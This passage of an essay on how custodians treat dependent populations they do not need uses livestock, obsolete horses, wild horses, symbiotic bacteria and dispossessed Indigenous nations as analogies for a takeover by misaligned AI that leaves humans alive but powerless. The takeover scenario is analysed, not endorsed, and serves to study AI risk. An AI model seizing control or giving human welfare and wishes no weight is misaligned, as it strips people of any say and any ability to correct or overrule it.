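# How indifferent optimizers treat populations they do not need

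## What does it mean to be kept alive by something that does not need you?

In some accounts of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI), people survive. Suppose that AI systems run the power stations, farms, ports and armies, and design and build their own replacements. They don't need human workers, taxpayers or soldiers, and no strike, vote or lawsuit changes what they do. Several billion people go on living, perhaps in comfort, perhaps on whatever land the systems don't plan to use. Nobody consults them. How much water they get, how many children they may have and how far they may travel all depend on what the systems are doing at the time.

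Researchers call this outcome permanent disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define it as a lasting loss of humanity's say over the direction of civilization, together with the loss of any realistic way to win it back. They separate it from extinction and from the collapse of civilization, since it could arrive while people stay healthy and even rich. One road to it is an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain effectively all power without human agreement. The usual culprit is a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals depart seriously from what its developers intended, and estimates of how many people would outlive such a takeover vary enormously. Another road is slower: people delegate more and more important decisions, then lose the institutions that would let them take those decisions back. Delegation alone does not count, Sienicki and Sienicki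 add, so long as a society can still replace its systems or overrule them. (Whether people should ever make the transfer on purpose, in a so-called handover of lasting control, is a separate dispute.)

Nobody has lived under an AI that does not need people, so the evidence about how one would treat them is indirect. Some comes from farm animals, working horses after the engine arrived, and microbes that live inside other organisms. Some comes from Indigenous nations on reservations, patients in asylums, children in orphanages, and citizens whose labour a state stopped needing. All have lived at the mercy of a much stronger party, and most were of little use to it. What determined how each group fared, and would the same factors affect how an AI treats people?

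### Some neutral vocabulary

Comparing a beef herd with an orphanage requires terms that fit both. An *indifferent optimizer* is an agent or process that pursues a goal in which a population's welfare and wishes carry little or no weight. The term has to cover governments, machines and natural selection, which has no goals in the ordinary sense but does push living things steadily in one direction.

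A *custodian* is the party that controls a dependent population's food, land, movement or survival. The population is *dependent* if it cannot secure its own survival unless the custodian acts or refrains from acting. Neither term implies judgement, and parents are custodians too. Political philosophers use a harsher term, *domination*, for a related idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists broadly agree that domination is an unconstrained and unjust kind of power that lets its holders control the conditions under which others act. A custodian has that control but may or may not hold it unjustly, and the question of justice makes no sense when the custodian is natural selection.

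*Need* is the custodian's reliance on the population for labour, products, taxes, soldiers or consent. A medieval king needed peasants for grain and for his army, which gave him some reason to keep them alive and avoid driving them to revolt, whatever he thought of them. Every peasant benefited from that reason, even though no single peasant could influence the king. The blog post *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025) argues that rule by AI might make little practical difference to most people, because the median human is already almost totally disempowered and always has been. This is largely right about individuals, but in the AI scenario the ruler no longer needs the population and so loses that reason to keep people alive.

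*Side-effect harm* is unintended harm to a population that is in the way of the custodian's activities or exposed to their byproducts. For example, a smelter's smoke can kill the orchard next door even though the owner does not mean to harm it.

Finally, people are *kept but not heeded* if the custodian's action or restraint keeps them alive and they have no influence over how it treats them. They may be comfortable. The online essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts that humanity will end up in roughly this position, living well on a tiny share of the available resources. One commenter on the essay suggests that humanity would survive if AIs spent the same fraction of their resources on humans as humans spend on things like endangered species. Another agrees, but objects that "we don't get to choose what existence means."

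### Malice, indifference and overriding care

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a badly specified objective or a reckless institution can do damage without any hostility in the machine. People tend to picture dangerous machines as hateful, so they start by asking whether a machine is hostile, which Sienicki and Sienicki call the wrong first question. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay that matches thirteen worries about superintelligent AI with historical parallels, similarly argues that human preferences would stop mattering because people would no longer have the power to enforce them.

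Indifference also differs from a kind of care that takes no notice of what people want. A rough formula helps to keep the attitudes apart. Suppose a custodian picks whichever action scores highest on

*G* + *aW* + *bP*

where *G* is progress toward the custodian's own goal, *W* is how well the population fares, and *P* is how far the population gets what it asks for. The weights *a* and *b* say how much *G* the custodian would give up for the sake of each. A malicious custodian has a negative *a*: it will pay to make people worse off. An indifferent one has both weights at zero or close to it, and spends nothing either to hurt people or to spare them. Under overriding care, *a* is positive and *b* is zero. The custodian pays to make people better off by its own lights, and their objections do not count.

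The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry defines paternalism as interference with people against their will, "defended or motivated by" a claim that they will be better off or safer. A government can defend an interference as kindness without being motivated by kindness, so official justifications are a poor guide to motives in historical cases. A better guide is whether the custodian kept spending on people's welfare after a bad harvest or a budget cut. Some of that spending should survive if *a* is well above zero, whereas a custodian with *a* close to zero will stop helping once it has to give something up to continue.

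All of these attitudes can lead to the same life. A family whose village was flooded for a reservoir cannot tell from the result whether the engineers hated the village, forgot about it or thought the inhabitants would be happier in town. But the kind of appeal that could have saved the village depends on the engineers' attitude. Evidence of suffering might move a custodian that cares and would encourage a malicious one, but an indifferent custodian would treat it only as information.

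### What still matters to an indifferent custodian

If both weights are zero, a population's fate depends entirely on how it affects *G*. It can affect *G* through its usefulness, the land and resources it occupies, what it consumes, the trouble it can make, and any powerful advocates it has.

Being useful to a superintelligence could give it a reason to keep humans alive, but also a reason to exploit them, so writers who agree that humans would be useless to it can still draw opposite conclusions. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* presents this uselessness as reassuring. Factory-farmed animals suffer as a by-product of the processes that extract value from them, and an AI that extracts nothing from humans has no such reason to make them suffer. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone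 Dies*, offers no such reassurance. It argues that humans would only slow a superintelligence down, as already happens in chess, where a human and an AI together play worse than the AI alone. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, on the same site, argues that even having a use for people would not help them much. If an AI prized the sort of truths people utter, for example, the people now alive would be far from its most efficient source of them.

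These arguments are more compatible than their tones suggest. An optimizer that has a use for a population has a reason to keep it alive, and also a reason to keep it in whatever condition yields the most. It loses both reasons when it no longer has a use for the population.

A population may also live in a place whose resources the custodian wants, such as land, water or minerals, or in the AI case sunlight and the matter of the planet itself. Being useless to the custodian then doesn't protect the population. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* gives the example of British settlers in Australia, who seized land, reshaped ecosystems and devastated the original communities while treating Aboriginal values and institutions as negligible. Much side-effect harm starts this way, because a custodian's plans for a place can harm the inhabitants even if it has no opinion about them.

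Keeping a population alive takes food and guards, but it also leaves land idle and delays projects. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* observes that the species now under pressure are those whose preservation requires a significant sacrifice of some kind, and argues that a sufficiently advanced AI could ensure humanity's survival with little sacrifice. But if the weight *a* is exactly zero, any sacrifice at all is enough to decide against keeping the population. The essay accepts this, and its argument requires some slight regard for humans, comparable to what people might feel for a civilization of intelligent octopuses that they could safely spare while giving up very little. The word "almost" in the definition of an indifferent optimizer is therefore important, because a minute *a* may be enough to justify a minute sacrifice.

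A population that nobody needs gains no leverage by withholding work, but it can still riot, sabotage, spread disease or, in the AI case, build a rival system. Sometimes this wins concessions, because conceding is easier than policing. It can just as easily lead to policing, or something worse, if that is the easier way to stop the trouble. The same essay lists damage to human activities among the things that make a species hard to preserve. It predicts that this problem will fade once an AI's advantage is large enough, and any bargaining power that came from causing trouble would presumably fade too.

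A population with none of these means of influence may still have an advocate who does. A church, a foreign government, a court or a wealthy horse lover has its own priorities, and enough power that the custodian must take them into account. But the advocate may be wrong about what the population wants, as when retired horses are given the kind of meadow that horse lovers think horses like.

### An uneven set of cases

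No historical or biological case matches the AI scenario on all of these counts. Livestock serve as a contrast because farmers use them, so their treatment is evidence of what happens to a population that its custodian needs but does not heed. Indigenous nations on reservations come closer, because settlers and governments wanted their land but mostly did not want their labour. Asylum patients occupied no land that anyone wanted, and they were chiefly a cost to the authorities that housed them.

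The claim that a custodian did not need a population has to be checked. In *Theorizing peripheral labor*, Cowan, Campbell and Kalb (2023) object to describing people who scrape a living in informal economies as "surplus" to capitalism, arguing that they are integral to it, often in hidden ways. A state or firm may call people superfluous while relying partly on their low-paid work. In that case, its treatment of them shows how it treated badly paid workers rather than people it did not need.

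The other difficulty is that human custodians were rarely wholly indifferent. Some hated their charges, some loved them, and many probably did both over a career. A cruelty in the record may therefore come from malice, or a kindness from sympathy, that an AI would not share. Natural selection involves neither feeling. It favours variants that leave more descendants and gives no weight to the creatures' welfare. But selection cannot plan ahead, strike a bargain or foresee a revolt, and an advanced AI presumably could, so neither source provides a case of foresight without human feeling.

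### What a historical case can show

An argument from analogy concludes that because a source and a target are alike in known ways, the target plausibly shares some further feature of the source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) illustrates this with an argument from the philosopher Thomas Reid. In 1785, Reid observed that the other planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, that they turn on their axes and that several have moons, so he thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they had inhabitants. The similarities were real but gave his conclusion little support, because they explain very little of why the Earth has life.

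The comparison between an Indian agent and an AI depends on whether the combination of wanted land and unwanted labour caused the treatment of people on the reservation, and whether an AI would face the same combination. Listing more resemblances between the two would add little. The best evidence on the first question comes from before-and-after comparisons in which the custodian and population stay the same and one factor changes, as when engines took over the work of horses. Such a case can show that a mechanism is possible, because it happened, and can give a fair idea of what triggered it.

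Cases of custodianship can show that a hypothesis is plausible enough to investigate, but they cannot supply a probability. The encyclopedia distinguishes this sense of "plausible" from a degree of belief, which on John Stuart Mill's view rises a little with every relevant resemblance. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) attempts to estimate a probability using reference classes, which are sets of comparable past events whose frequency gives a forecaster a starting point. But it acknowledges that superhuman AI is in a real sense unprecedented.

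It is hard to say what to count when estimating how often custodians harm the populations that depend on them. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* includes only cases in which a pattern has already caused serious harm, so it can show how things go wrong but not how often. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons, reports two related worries about arguing from precedent: there may be only one case to go on, and the historical record is biased. For dependent populations, the record is biased in the custodians' favor because they kept most of it.

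*Against most AI risk analogies* would go further and largely abandon analogies. It argues that they can convey that something is logically possible but not that it is plausible, and that writers choose them for the picture they evoke. Its example is a comparison, relayed by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, between training an AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee that might one day tear your face off. One could as easily pick a golden retriever. That is a fair complaint about any single vivid comparison, but it has less force against a set of cases that differ on stated factors and include some that turned out well. The retriever is also less reassuring than it seems, because an owner who adores it still decides whether it breeds and when it dies.

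The essay calls for detailed arguments about AI systems themselves in place of analogies. A commenter replied that nobody has a working theory of systems that do not exist yet, and that extrapolating from current trends is "reasoning by analogy with extra steps." Both are partly right, and the essay identifies a difference that choosing cases more carefully will not remove. People make AI systems, train them on human writing and select them for being helpful. That may or may not leave *a* comfortably above zero, and oxen and asylum patients are no guide, since they had no hand in designing the farmer or the asylum. Only the state comes close, because people build governments, and some governments later find that they can manage without the people's taxes.

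## How are animals and microbes treated while they are useful, and afterwards?

For about eighty years, the companies that breed meat chickens, or broilers, have acted as something close to a single-minded optimizer. They want more meat from less feed in fewer days. Chickens suit this because a hen can have around 120 offspring a year and a cock closer to a thousand, so breeders can keep the best few and discard the rest. *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry*, a review, dates the modern industry to the "Chicken of Tomorrow", a contest launched in 1945 whose winning lines went into the first commercial hybrids. Broilers took 10 to 12 weeks to reach market weight in the 1950s and now take five or six.

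### How breeding for meat changed the chicken

Better feed could explain some of that speed. The University of Alberta keeps two strains of chicken that have not been selectively bred, one since 1957 and the other since 1978. To separate the effects of feed and breeding, researchers there raised 180 chicks of each strain, and 180 of a commercial strain from 2005, on the same modern diet.

| | 1957 strain | 1978 strain | 2005 strain |
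|---|---|---|---|
| Average weight at 56 days | 905 g | 1,808 g | 4,202 g |
| Feed per gram of weight gained, first 42 days | 2.88 g | 1.90 g | 1.67 g |
| Feed per gram of breast meat, days 22 to 56 | 28.2 g | 17.0 g | 9.4 g |

The 1957 birds wasted a good deal of their food, which makes their feed figures look worse than they should but doesn't affect the weights. The main breast muscle also made up a roughly 80 percent larger share of the body in the 2005 birds than in the 1957 birds.

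Early breeders selected chickens for weight, feed consumption and meat yield because those traits were valuable, easy to measure and strongly heritable. They did not select for walking ability, and this omission did not require any dislike of chickens.

*Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (Knowles, Kestin and colleagues, 2008) reports a survey, commissioned by the British government, of how well chickens raised for meat could walk. Five producers with more than half of UK output took part, and two other large companies declined. Trained vets visited 176 flocks about three days before slaughter and scored the gait of roughly 51,000 birds from 0 (completely normal) to 5 (unable to stand). At an average age of 40 days, 27.6 percent of birds scored 3 or worse. Studies with painkillers suggest that birds in this range can be in pain. About 3.3 percent could hardly walk, even though every company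 had a policy of culling the lamest birds.

Most of the conditions associated with better walking also slow growth. Gait improved with each extra hour of darkness, when chickens eat little or nothing, and worsened with each extra day of age. It was also better in flocks fed dusty, broken pellets, probably because those birds ate less. Knowles and colleagues concluded that producers could reduce lameness but would probably lose growth and output. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* estimates that slower-growing birds, bred to reach 2.2 kg in 56 days instead of the current 34 or 35, would need 27 percent more feed energy to reach that weight.

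Some of the lameness cannot be excused this way. On the vets' first visits, 8.5 percent of birds at one of the five companies scored 3 or worse, against 22.7 to 29.7 percent at the others, though all five sold into the same market. A custodian that gives welfare no weight has no reason to look for harms it could remove cheaply, because even looking takes effort.

The link between fast growth and poor health in broilers has held up fairly well. *Impact of Growth Rate on the Welfare of Broilers* (Riber and Wurtz, 2024) reviewed the research and found that faster-growing birds have more leg, skin and heart disorders, cope worse with heat and die more often. One exception is a Danish study, *Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death*, which found no significant difference in leg disorders between production types among broilers that had died or been put down on farms.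 But dead birds are weak evidence about how well the survivors walked, so the study counts less against the link than it first seems to.

### What hens will work for

Researchers can learn what chickens prefer by letting them choose. Broekmeulen, van Niekerk and colleagues (2026), in *Research note*, let 24 laying hens move between four compartments that held sand or peat under dim or bright light. The hens clearly preferred peat for dustbathing, which is how chickens clean their feathers. A test like this ranks the options but doesn't show how strongly the hens prefer one to another, so they might care about peat intensely or very little.

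To find out how much an animal wants something, researchers charge for it. *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment* describes the standard method, which borrows from consumer economics. The animal has to press a lever, cross water or push through a weighted door, and the experimenter raises the effort step by step and records how much the animal still consumes. The result is a demand curve. Its steepness is the elasticity,

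(Δ*Q* / *Q*) / (Δ*p* / *p*)

where *Q* is the amount consumed and *p* is the price in effort. An elasticity near zero means that the animal goes on paying almost whatever the price, as it would for a necessity. For a luxury, consumption drops quickly.

Researchers usually measure how much an animal wants something against how much it wants food. In *Broiler Chicks’ Motivation for Different Wood Beddings and Amounts of Soiling*, the chicks had to push doors weighing up to 30 percent of a typical chick's body weight. They worked hardest for feed, as adult hens had in earlier work by the biologist Marian Dawkins. They worked no harder for one kind of bedding than another, although the researchers had expected them to. These tests can therefore show that animals care less about something than people assume, as well as more.

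Some things hens want are expensive to provide. *Welfare of broilers on farm*, a review from the European Food Safety Authority, ranks nesting among their most strongly motivated behaviours. Before laying, a hen looks for a suitable site and builds a nest, and she prefers one with a back, sides and a roof.

Farmers who keep hens loose in a barn have a commercial reason to provide nest boxes the hens like, because a hen that dislikes the boxes lays on the floor and someone has to find the egg. In a bare cage, the egg rolls onto a conveyor belt wherever the hen lays it. A caged hen presumably wants a nest just as much, but the farmer loses no eggs by ignoring that. In the formula from the previous section, *b* (the weight on what the population asks for) can be zero in both systems. The barn hen gets a nest because her preference happens to affect *G*, the farmer's own goal.

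Chickens will work harder for food than for bedding, and farmers supply food generously because it turns into meat. Darkness reduces their growth, and the flocks in the British survey got an average of 2.9 hours of it a day.

### Surplus chicks and calves

Specialised breeding also produces animals with no use. Egg producers buy a different kind of chicken, which breeders have selected to turn feed into eggs, and half of the chicks are male. Males don't lay eggs, and they grow so much more slowly than broilers that rearing them for meat usually loses money. Hatcheries kill most of them within about a day of hatching, with gas or in a high-speed grinder. The usual estimate is that around seven billion are killed each year worldwide.

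Most countries allow the egg industry to kill newly hatched male chicks, and no US federal law forbids it. Germany banned the practice from the start of 2022. France followed a year later, with an exemption for some white-feathered breeds, and Italy passed a ban to take effect at the end of 2026.

The bans became affordable when hatcheries learned to sex eggs before they hatch. Some machines draw a little fluid through the shell and test it for hormones or DNA. Others shine light through the shell to detect the colour of the growing feathers, which differs between the sexes in many brown breeds. The hatchery then destroys the male eggs, at a cost of perhaps a cent or two for each egg the surviving hens lay. German law requires hatcheries to do this before the thirteenth day of incubation, to avoid killing embryos that might feel pain.

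Egg sexing spares male chicks a violent death, but it does not lead farmers to raise them. Some German farmers tried raising these "brother roosters" and charging more for the eggs to cover the loss, but most of the industry found it cheaper to prevent the males from hatching.

Dairy farms have a milder version of the problem. A cow gives milk only after she calves, so a herd produces more calves than it needs as replacements, and the males of a dairy breed make poor beef. Farmers have shot them at birth, sent them to slaughter within days or sold them cheaply for veal. New Zealand slaughters well over a million very young calves a year. Britain's main farm-assurance scheme set 2023 as the deadline for ending the routine killing of healthy calves. A surplus calf's prospects depend mainly on what somebody will pay for it, except in places such as India, where most states restrict cattle slaughter.

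That price has changed a lot. Farmers can use sexed semen to get daughters from their best cows, and breed the rest of the herd with semen from beef bulls to get crossbred calves that fatten well. American beef cattle were scarce by 2025, and week-old crossbreds were selling for around a thousand dollars. Farmers had often skimped on a bull calf's first milk, which protects it from disease, but skimping makes little sense with an animal worth that much. The crossbreds, which later go to feedlots, get better care than those bull calves did.

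### Working horses after the engine

Male chicks were never useful to the egg industry, but horses were essential to farming until trucks, cars and above all tractors replaced most of them within a couple of generations. American farms had roughly 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. The animals had to be fed even when there was no ploughing to do, and at the peak about a quarter of the country's harvested cropland was used to grow their feed.

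Horse numbers fell because farmers did not breed enough foals to replace the horses that died. The decline took 45 years, longer than a horse lives, and almost every horse alive in 1915 would have been dead by 1945 in any case. Slaughter accounted for some of the decline. From the 1920s a plant in Rockford, Illinois, canned horsemeat as dog food under the name Ken-L Ration, and its buyers took free-roaming horses off the western range as well as worn-out farm animals. But owners had always sold old working horses for their hides and fat, so an obsolete horse often met the same end as a useful one, only some years sooner.

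The number of horses later recovered to about six to nine million, depending on the year and the estimate. Few of these horses pull loads. People keep them to ride, race, show or have as companions. A pleasure horse today probably lives better than a streetcar horse of the 1880s, which wore out after a few years of work. But it also depends on its owner's affection and income. When either runs out, the horse may be sent to Mexico or Canada for slaughter, because the last American plants closed in 2007.

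The number of horses and mules fell by almost 90% as the need for their work disappeared. The recovery came from a new kind of demand that nobody in 1915 could have guaranteed.

### Wild horses on public land

Tens of thousands of American horses do no work and have no owner. They and wild burros (small donkeys) live mostly on western land run by the Bureau of Land Management, a federal agency, and a 1971 law protects them. The Congressional Research Service's *Wild Horse and Burro Management* (2025) describes what the law requires when officials decide that a range has too many animals. Officials must destroy old, sick and lame animals, and capture healthy surplus animals and offer them for adoption. If nobody wants the healthy animals, the law requires officials to destroy them too, "in the most humane and cost efficient manner possible."

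Officials have not used that last power since 1982. In most years Congress uses the annual spending law to forbid the bureau from spending money on killing healthy animals or on sales that lead to slaughter. But in 2004 Congress ordered the sale "without limitation" of animals that were over ten years old or that adopters had passed over three times. The bureau's policy is still not to sell to slaughterhouses.

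The permanent law requires killing healthy horses that nobody will take, and their survival depends largely on a clause that Congress has to keep renewing. President Trump's budget for fiscal year 2026 left the clause out. According to the advocacy group American Wild Horse Conservation (2026), the spending bill that both houses passed in January 2026 kept it and offered up to $11 million for contraceptive vaccines.

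The program sets a population target for each area, which the Bureau of Land Management's *Program Data* defines as the number of animals that can thrive in balance with the land's other resources and uses. The national maximum is 25,592. In March 2026 the bureau estimated that 85,466 horses and burros were on the range, and in May it was keeping another 58,025 in corrals and pastures. One of the other uses is grazing by private livestock, which far outnumber the horses, according to *BLM wild horse and burro population estimate climbs; 14,378 to be captured*, from the advocacy group Return to Freedom. The land can support only so many animals, and thirst and starvation are real dangers, but the target for horses also depends on how much grass the government has allocated to cattle.

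The Carter Reservoir herd in northern California had 473 horses and a lower target of 25, according to Wild Horse Education (2026), another advocacy group. After removing the other 448, the bureau plans to give all 15 remaining mares a contraceptive vaccine. The group argues that a herd generally needs at least 150 animals to stay genetically viable.

The bureau spent about $153 million on the program in fiscal year 2024, two-thirds of it on keeping removed animals in holding. The Congressional Research Service reports that an animal costs about $5 a day to keep in a corral and $2 on pasture, at 2020 prices, and that one nobody takes costs an average of around $27,500 over its lifetime. Finding an animal a private home costs the bureau about $1,500. Since 2017 Congress has also let other government agencies take surplus animals for work, and they took 32 in fiscal year 2025.

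Herds can double in about four years, so the bureau removes animals, and feeding them uses up money that might have prevented births and so reduced later removals. Only 4 percent of the 2024 spending went to slowing population growth. Return to Freedom calculates that the population was within 723 animals of its level five years earlier, after more than 63,000 removals. The most common fertility vaccine is generally effective for only one year and costs roughly $2,500 per mare, mostly because wild horses avoid people and crews must round them up first. A newer one can last four years or more with a booster. The bureau gave 921 fertility treatments of all kinds in fiscal year 2025.

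In September 2026 the bureau announced a much larger effort, with $30 million from the Department of Agriculture, which would pay for 12,000 treatments at $2,500 a mare. Groups that had been pressing the government to give up helicopter roundups welcomed the money, as Cohen reported in *BLM announces major investment in fertility control for wild horses* (2026). But the roundups will continue through fiscal year 2027, according to Western Livestock Journal's *BLM invests in fertility control for wild horses* (2026), and the bureau describes them as a way to "rescue" animals from a deteriorating, drought-stricken range. It has also tightened its terms of sale by requiring buyers to certify that they will not knowingly or carelessly pass an animal to anyone who might turn it into a commercial product.

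The government does not seem indifferent to wild horses. Its annual funding for them rose from $20.4 million in 2000 to $142 million in 2025, though they return almost nothing to it, and a custodian that gave their welfare no weight would have followed the 1971 law to its last step. The regard comes from members of the public, many of whom are fond of wild horses and some of whom organise. The horses themselves have no influence over where they live, which herd they belong to or whether they breed.

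### Custodians that feel nothing

Natural selection, which has no sympathy, has produced many arrangements in which one organism houses, feeds and controls another. Bacteria presumably cannot suffer, so these cases are evidence about control and disposal rather than welfare.

Soybeans and other legumes house bacteria called rhizobia in nodules on their roots. The bacteria convert, or "fix", nitrogen gas from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them in return. Fixing nitrogen takes a lot of energy, and several strains can share one plant, so a strain that took the food without fixing nitrogen should outbreed the others while benefiting from their work. Biologists wanted to know why such cheats had not taken over.

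*Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism* (Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues, 2003) describes an experiment on a strain of bacteria that normally cooperates by fixing nitrogen for its host plant. The researchers replaced the air around the bacteria with a mixture of argon and oxygen, so the bacteria could still breathe but had no nitrogen to fix. They did this to whole plants, to half of a plant's root system and to individual nodules, and the bacteria's reproductive success fell by about half. The plants appeared to be cutting the oxygen supply to nodules that provided no nitrogen.

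The researchers had prevented these healthy bacteria from fixing nitrogen, and the plant responded to the missing nitrogen regardless of its cause. Such a response can evolve without any plan to make the bacteria cooperate. *Sanctions and mutualism stability*, by West, Kiers and colleagues, models a plant that benefits directly from sending more resources to its better nodules.

A more recent experiment on a relative of alfalfa included a treatment that resembles obsolescence. *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* compared normal nodules with nodules in three altered conditions. In the first, the bacteria were mutants that could not fix nitrogen. In the second, normal bacteria were kept in argon, which deprived them of nitrogen gas. In the third, normal bacteria had all the nitrogen gas they needed, but the researchers gave the plant plenty of fertilizer. In all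 three conditions, the nodules changed in ways that indicated sanctions. A fertilized plant seems to withdraw support from capable partners once it can get nitrogen elsewhere.

According to the review *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis*, it is less clear that plants actively penalise poor nodules than that they favour good partners to begin with. *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential* notes that earlier experiments compared strains whose performance differed by about half, so plants might not detect or penalise a strain that is only slightly worse.

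Cereal weevils, a kind of small beetle, carry bacteria called *Sodalis* inside their cells and digest them when they are no longer useful. Vigneron, Masson and colleagues (2014), in *Insects Recycle Endosymbionts when the Benefit Is Over*, found that the bacteria multiply rapidly when a weevil becomes an adult and then disappear. A new adult briefly needs large amounts of two amino acids, tyrosine and phenylalanine, to build its hard shell. Grain contains little of either, but the bacteria make both. Yong (2014), in *Lessons from Nature*, reports that the bacteria in the gut quadruple in about a week and are gone within two weeks of the weevil's reaching adulthood. The weevil's cells break them down and recover some of the material that went into growing them.

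The weevil turns the two amino acids the bacteria make into DOPA, a substance it needs for its shell. Once the shell is finished, DOPA builds up and triggers the destruction of the bacteria. When the researchers fed DOPA to weevils, the bacteria disappeared two days early.

But the weevil spares a smaller group of *Sodalis* in its ovaries, and these pass to its offspring. They are clones or close relatives of the gut bacteria, which Yong compares to worker ants that die childless while the queen passes on many of the same genes. A lineage can therefore flourish by being useful even if many of the individuals in it do badly. Broiler chickens are another example. They are one of the most numerous kinds of bird on Earth, but they seldom live past six weeks.

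Some ants keep aphids, which are sap-sucking insects, and eat their sugary waste, called honeydew. Ants lose this food if the aphids wander off, and they have several ways to prevent that. They bite off the aphids' wings, and their secretions can stop wings from developing. *Ant semiochemicals limit apterous aphid dispersal* (Oliver, Mashanova and colleagues, 2007) showed that ant chemicals also slow down aphids that have no wings. According to Imperial College London's *Herding aphids* (2007), the researchers let ants walk across filter paper, then put aphids on it and tracked them with a camera. The aphids moved much more slowly than on clean paper. Aphids normally leave a dead leaf to look for food, but they were slower to do so when ants were around.

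It is unclear whether this harms the aphids. Ants fight off ladybirds and other predators, so an aphid that smells ants may benefit from staying put. But the ants also eat some of their aphids, and Discover's *Ants herd aphids with tranquilisers in their footsteps* notes that a stationary colony is exposed to parasitic wasps that can evade the ants. Oliver and colleagues leave both possibilities open in their paper. One of them, Vincent Jansen, goes further in the press release and says the ants manipulate the aphids "to their disadvantage". The paper's caution seems right, because the experiments showed that the ants' chemicals slow the aphids down but did not measure whether slower aphids leave fewer descendants.

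### The harms of use and the harms of disuse

Similar numbers of useful and useless birds suffer in the chicken industry. Knowles and colleagues put the number of broilers reared worldwide in comparable systems at about 20 billion. If the British rate of lameness held everywhere, which nobody has established, more than five billion of them would reach slaughter walking badly. The egg industry kills something like seven billion male chicks. Judged by suffering alone, the useful birds fare worse, because a lame broiler may be in pain for days or weeks, whereas a chick in a grinder dies in about a second.

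Harm to useful animals gets worse as breeders become more skilled. The 1957 broiler was also raised for meat, and its legs were probably safer than its successor's only because breeders had not yet got very far. Better breeding tools might one day produce stronger legs too, but only if somebody pays for them. When animals are no longer needed, much of the harm comes while their numbers are falling, and the survivors can do well afterwards, as many riding horses have. That gives some support to the reassuring view that an AI with no use for people would have no reason to farm them.

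Few of these useless populations survived on indifference alone. Surplus chicks and gut bacteria disappear. Horses recovered because people enjoy them. Voters also support the wild herds, but the government is still trying to reduce the herds on the range by more than two-thirds.

Its preferred long-term method is contraception, and humans control breeding in the other cases too. Poultry companies choose the parents, hatcheries destroy male eggs, and farmers stopped breeding their mares once they had tractors. Controlling breeding is cheap and can be almost painless. A vaccinated mare presumably doesn't care whether her line continues. Because people often care very strongly about this, the gentlest policy used on unwanted horses would be one of the harshest if a custodian applied it to humans.

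## What happened to Indigenous nations whose land was wanted and whose labour was not?

Most settlers in North America wanted Indigenous land and never relied on Indigenous labour, whereas American farmers relied on horses for generations before they stopped needing them. The historian Patrick Wolfe built a theory on the difference between colonisers who needed labour and those who needed land, and published its best-known version in 2006. Some colonisers, such as the Dutch in Java, lived off the work of the people they ruled, so they had to keep those people alive and working. Settlers who came to stay needed the land itself, and the inhabitants were in the way. Wolfe argued that settler colonies therefore tend toward "elimination", by which he meant killing the inhabitants, moving them elsewhere, or absorbing them until no separate nation was left to claim the land.

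### Did settlers have no use for Indigenous labour?

Settlers often tried to put local people to work but usually gave up. Wolfe (2013), in *The Settler Complex*, explains that it was unwise to rely on people they were trying to displace, that captive workers could escape to relatives who knew the country, and that imported diseases killed many of them. These reasons had nothing to do with anyone's ability to work. The founder of New Orleans proposed trading local captives for enslaved Africans from the Caribbean, because both groups would find it harder to escape in a place they did not know.

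The southern United States allows a comparison between two populations under the same government. In the 1830s the government uprooted about 70,000 people from five Native nations, largely to make room for cotton, and slaveholders brought in enslaved workers to grow it. Slaveholders had a financial reason to keep enslaved people alive, and the enslaved population kept growing after the legal import of captives ended in 1808. The government had no such reason to preserve the nations it removed. Being needed did nothing to free enslaved people, so the comparison concerns only survival.

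*Settler colonial studies* (Schayegh, 2024) brings together several objections historians have made to Wolfe's distinction. Settlers from Kenya to Algeria exploited local labour heavily. Rulers who needed labour could also be as murderous as any settler. In the Congo Free State, the private property of Belgium's king, managers forced people to work with such violence that hundreds of thousands, and possibly millions, died. In California, an 1850 state law let settlers bind Native people, including children, to work for them, while the state paid militias to kill others.

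Wolfe accepts some exceptions, including the cattle stations of northern Australia. Their owners depended on Aboriginal stockmen, and in 1966 the Gurindji people used that dependence by going on strike for equal pay, with help from trade unions. Their campaign became a claim to the land, and the government handed some of it back in 1975. But once stations had to pay equal wages, many employed far fewer Aboriginal workers.

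The distinction therefore works better as an account of two pressures, which can act on the same people at different times, than as a way to sort countries into two groups. On the North American Plains, the pressure changed within about 15 years.

### How the bison disappeared

For most of the nineteenth century, outsiders had uses for the Plains nations. Traders bought their bison robes and their pemmican, a mixture of dried meat and fat that kept for years. Native tanning methods were slow, and Europeans had no commercial way to turn raw bison hides into leather. The United States also wanted to build railways across the Plains, and in the late 1860s it negotiated treaties in which nations gave up large tracts of land in return for goods, annual payments and the exclusive right to hunt the remaining herds.

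In 1871, tanners in England and Germany worked out how to make good leather from raw bison hides. *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes* (Feir, Gillezeau and Jones, 2023) describes how white hunters then poured onto the Plains, and about a million hides went to France and England in 1875 alone. The southern herd was gone by 1879 and the northern one by 1883, leaving fewer than 500 of roughly eight million bison.

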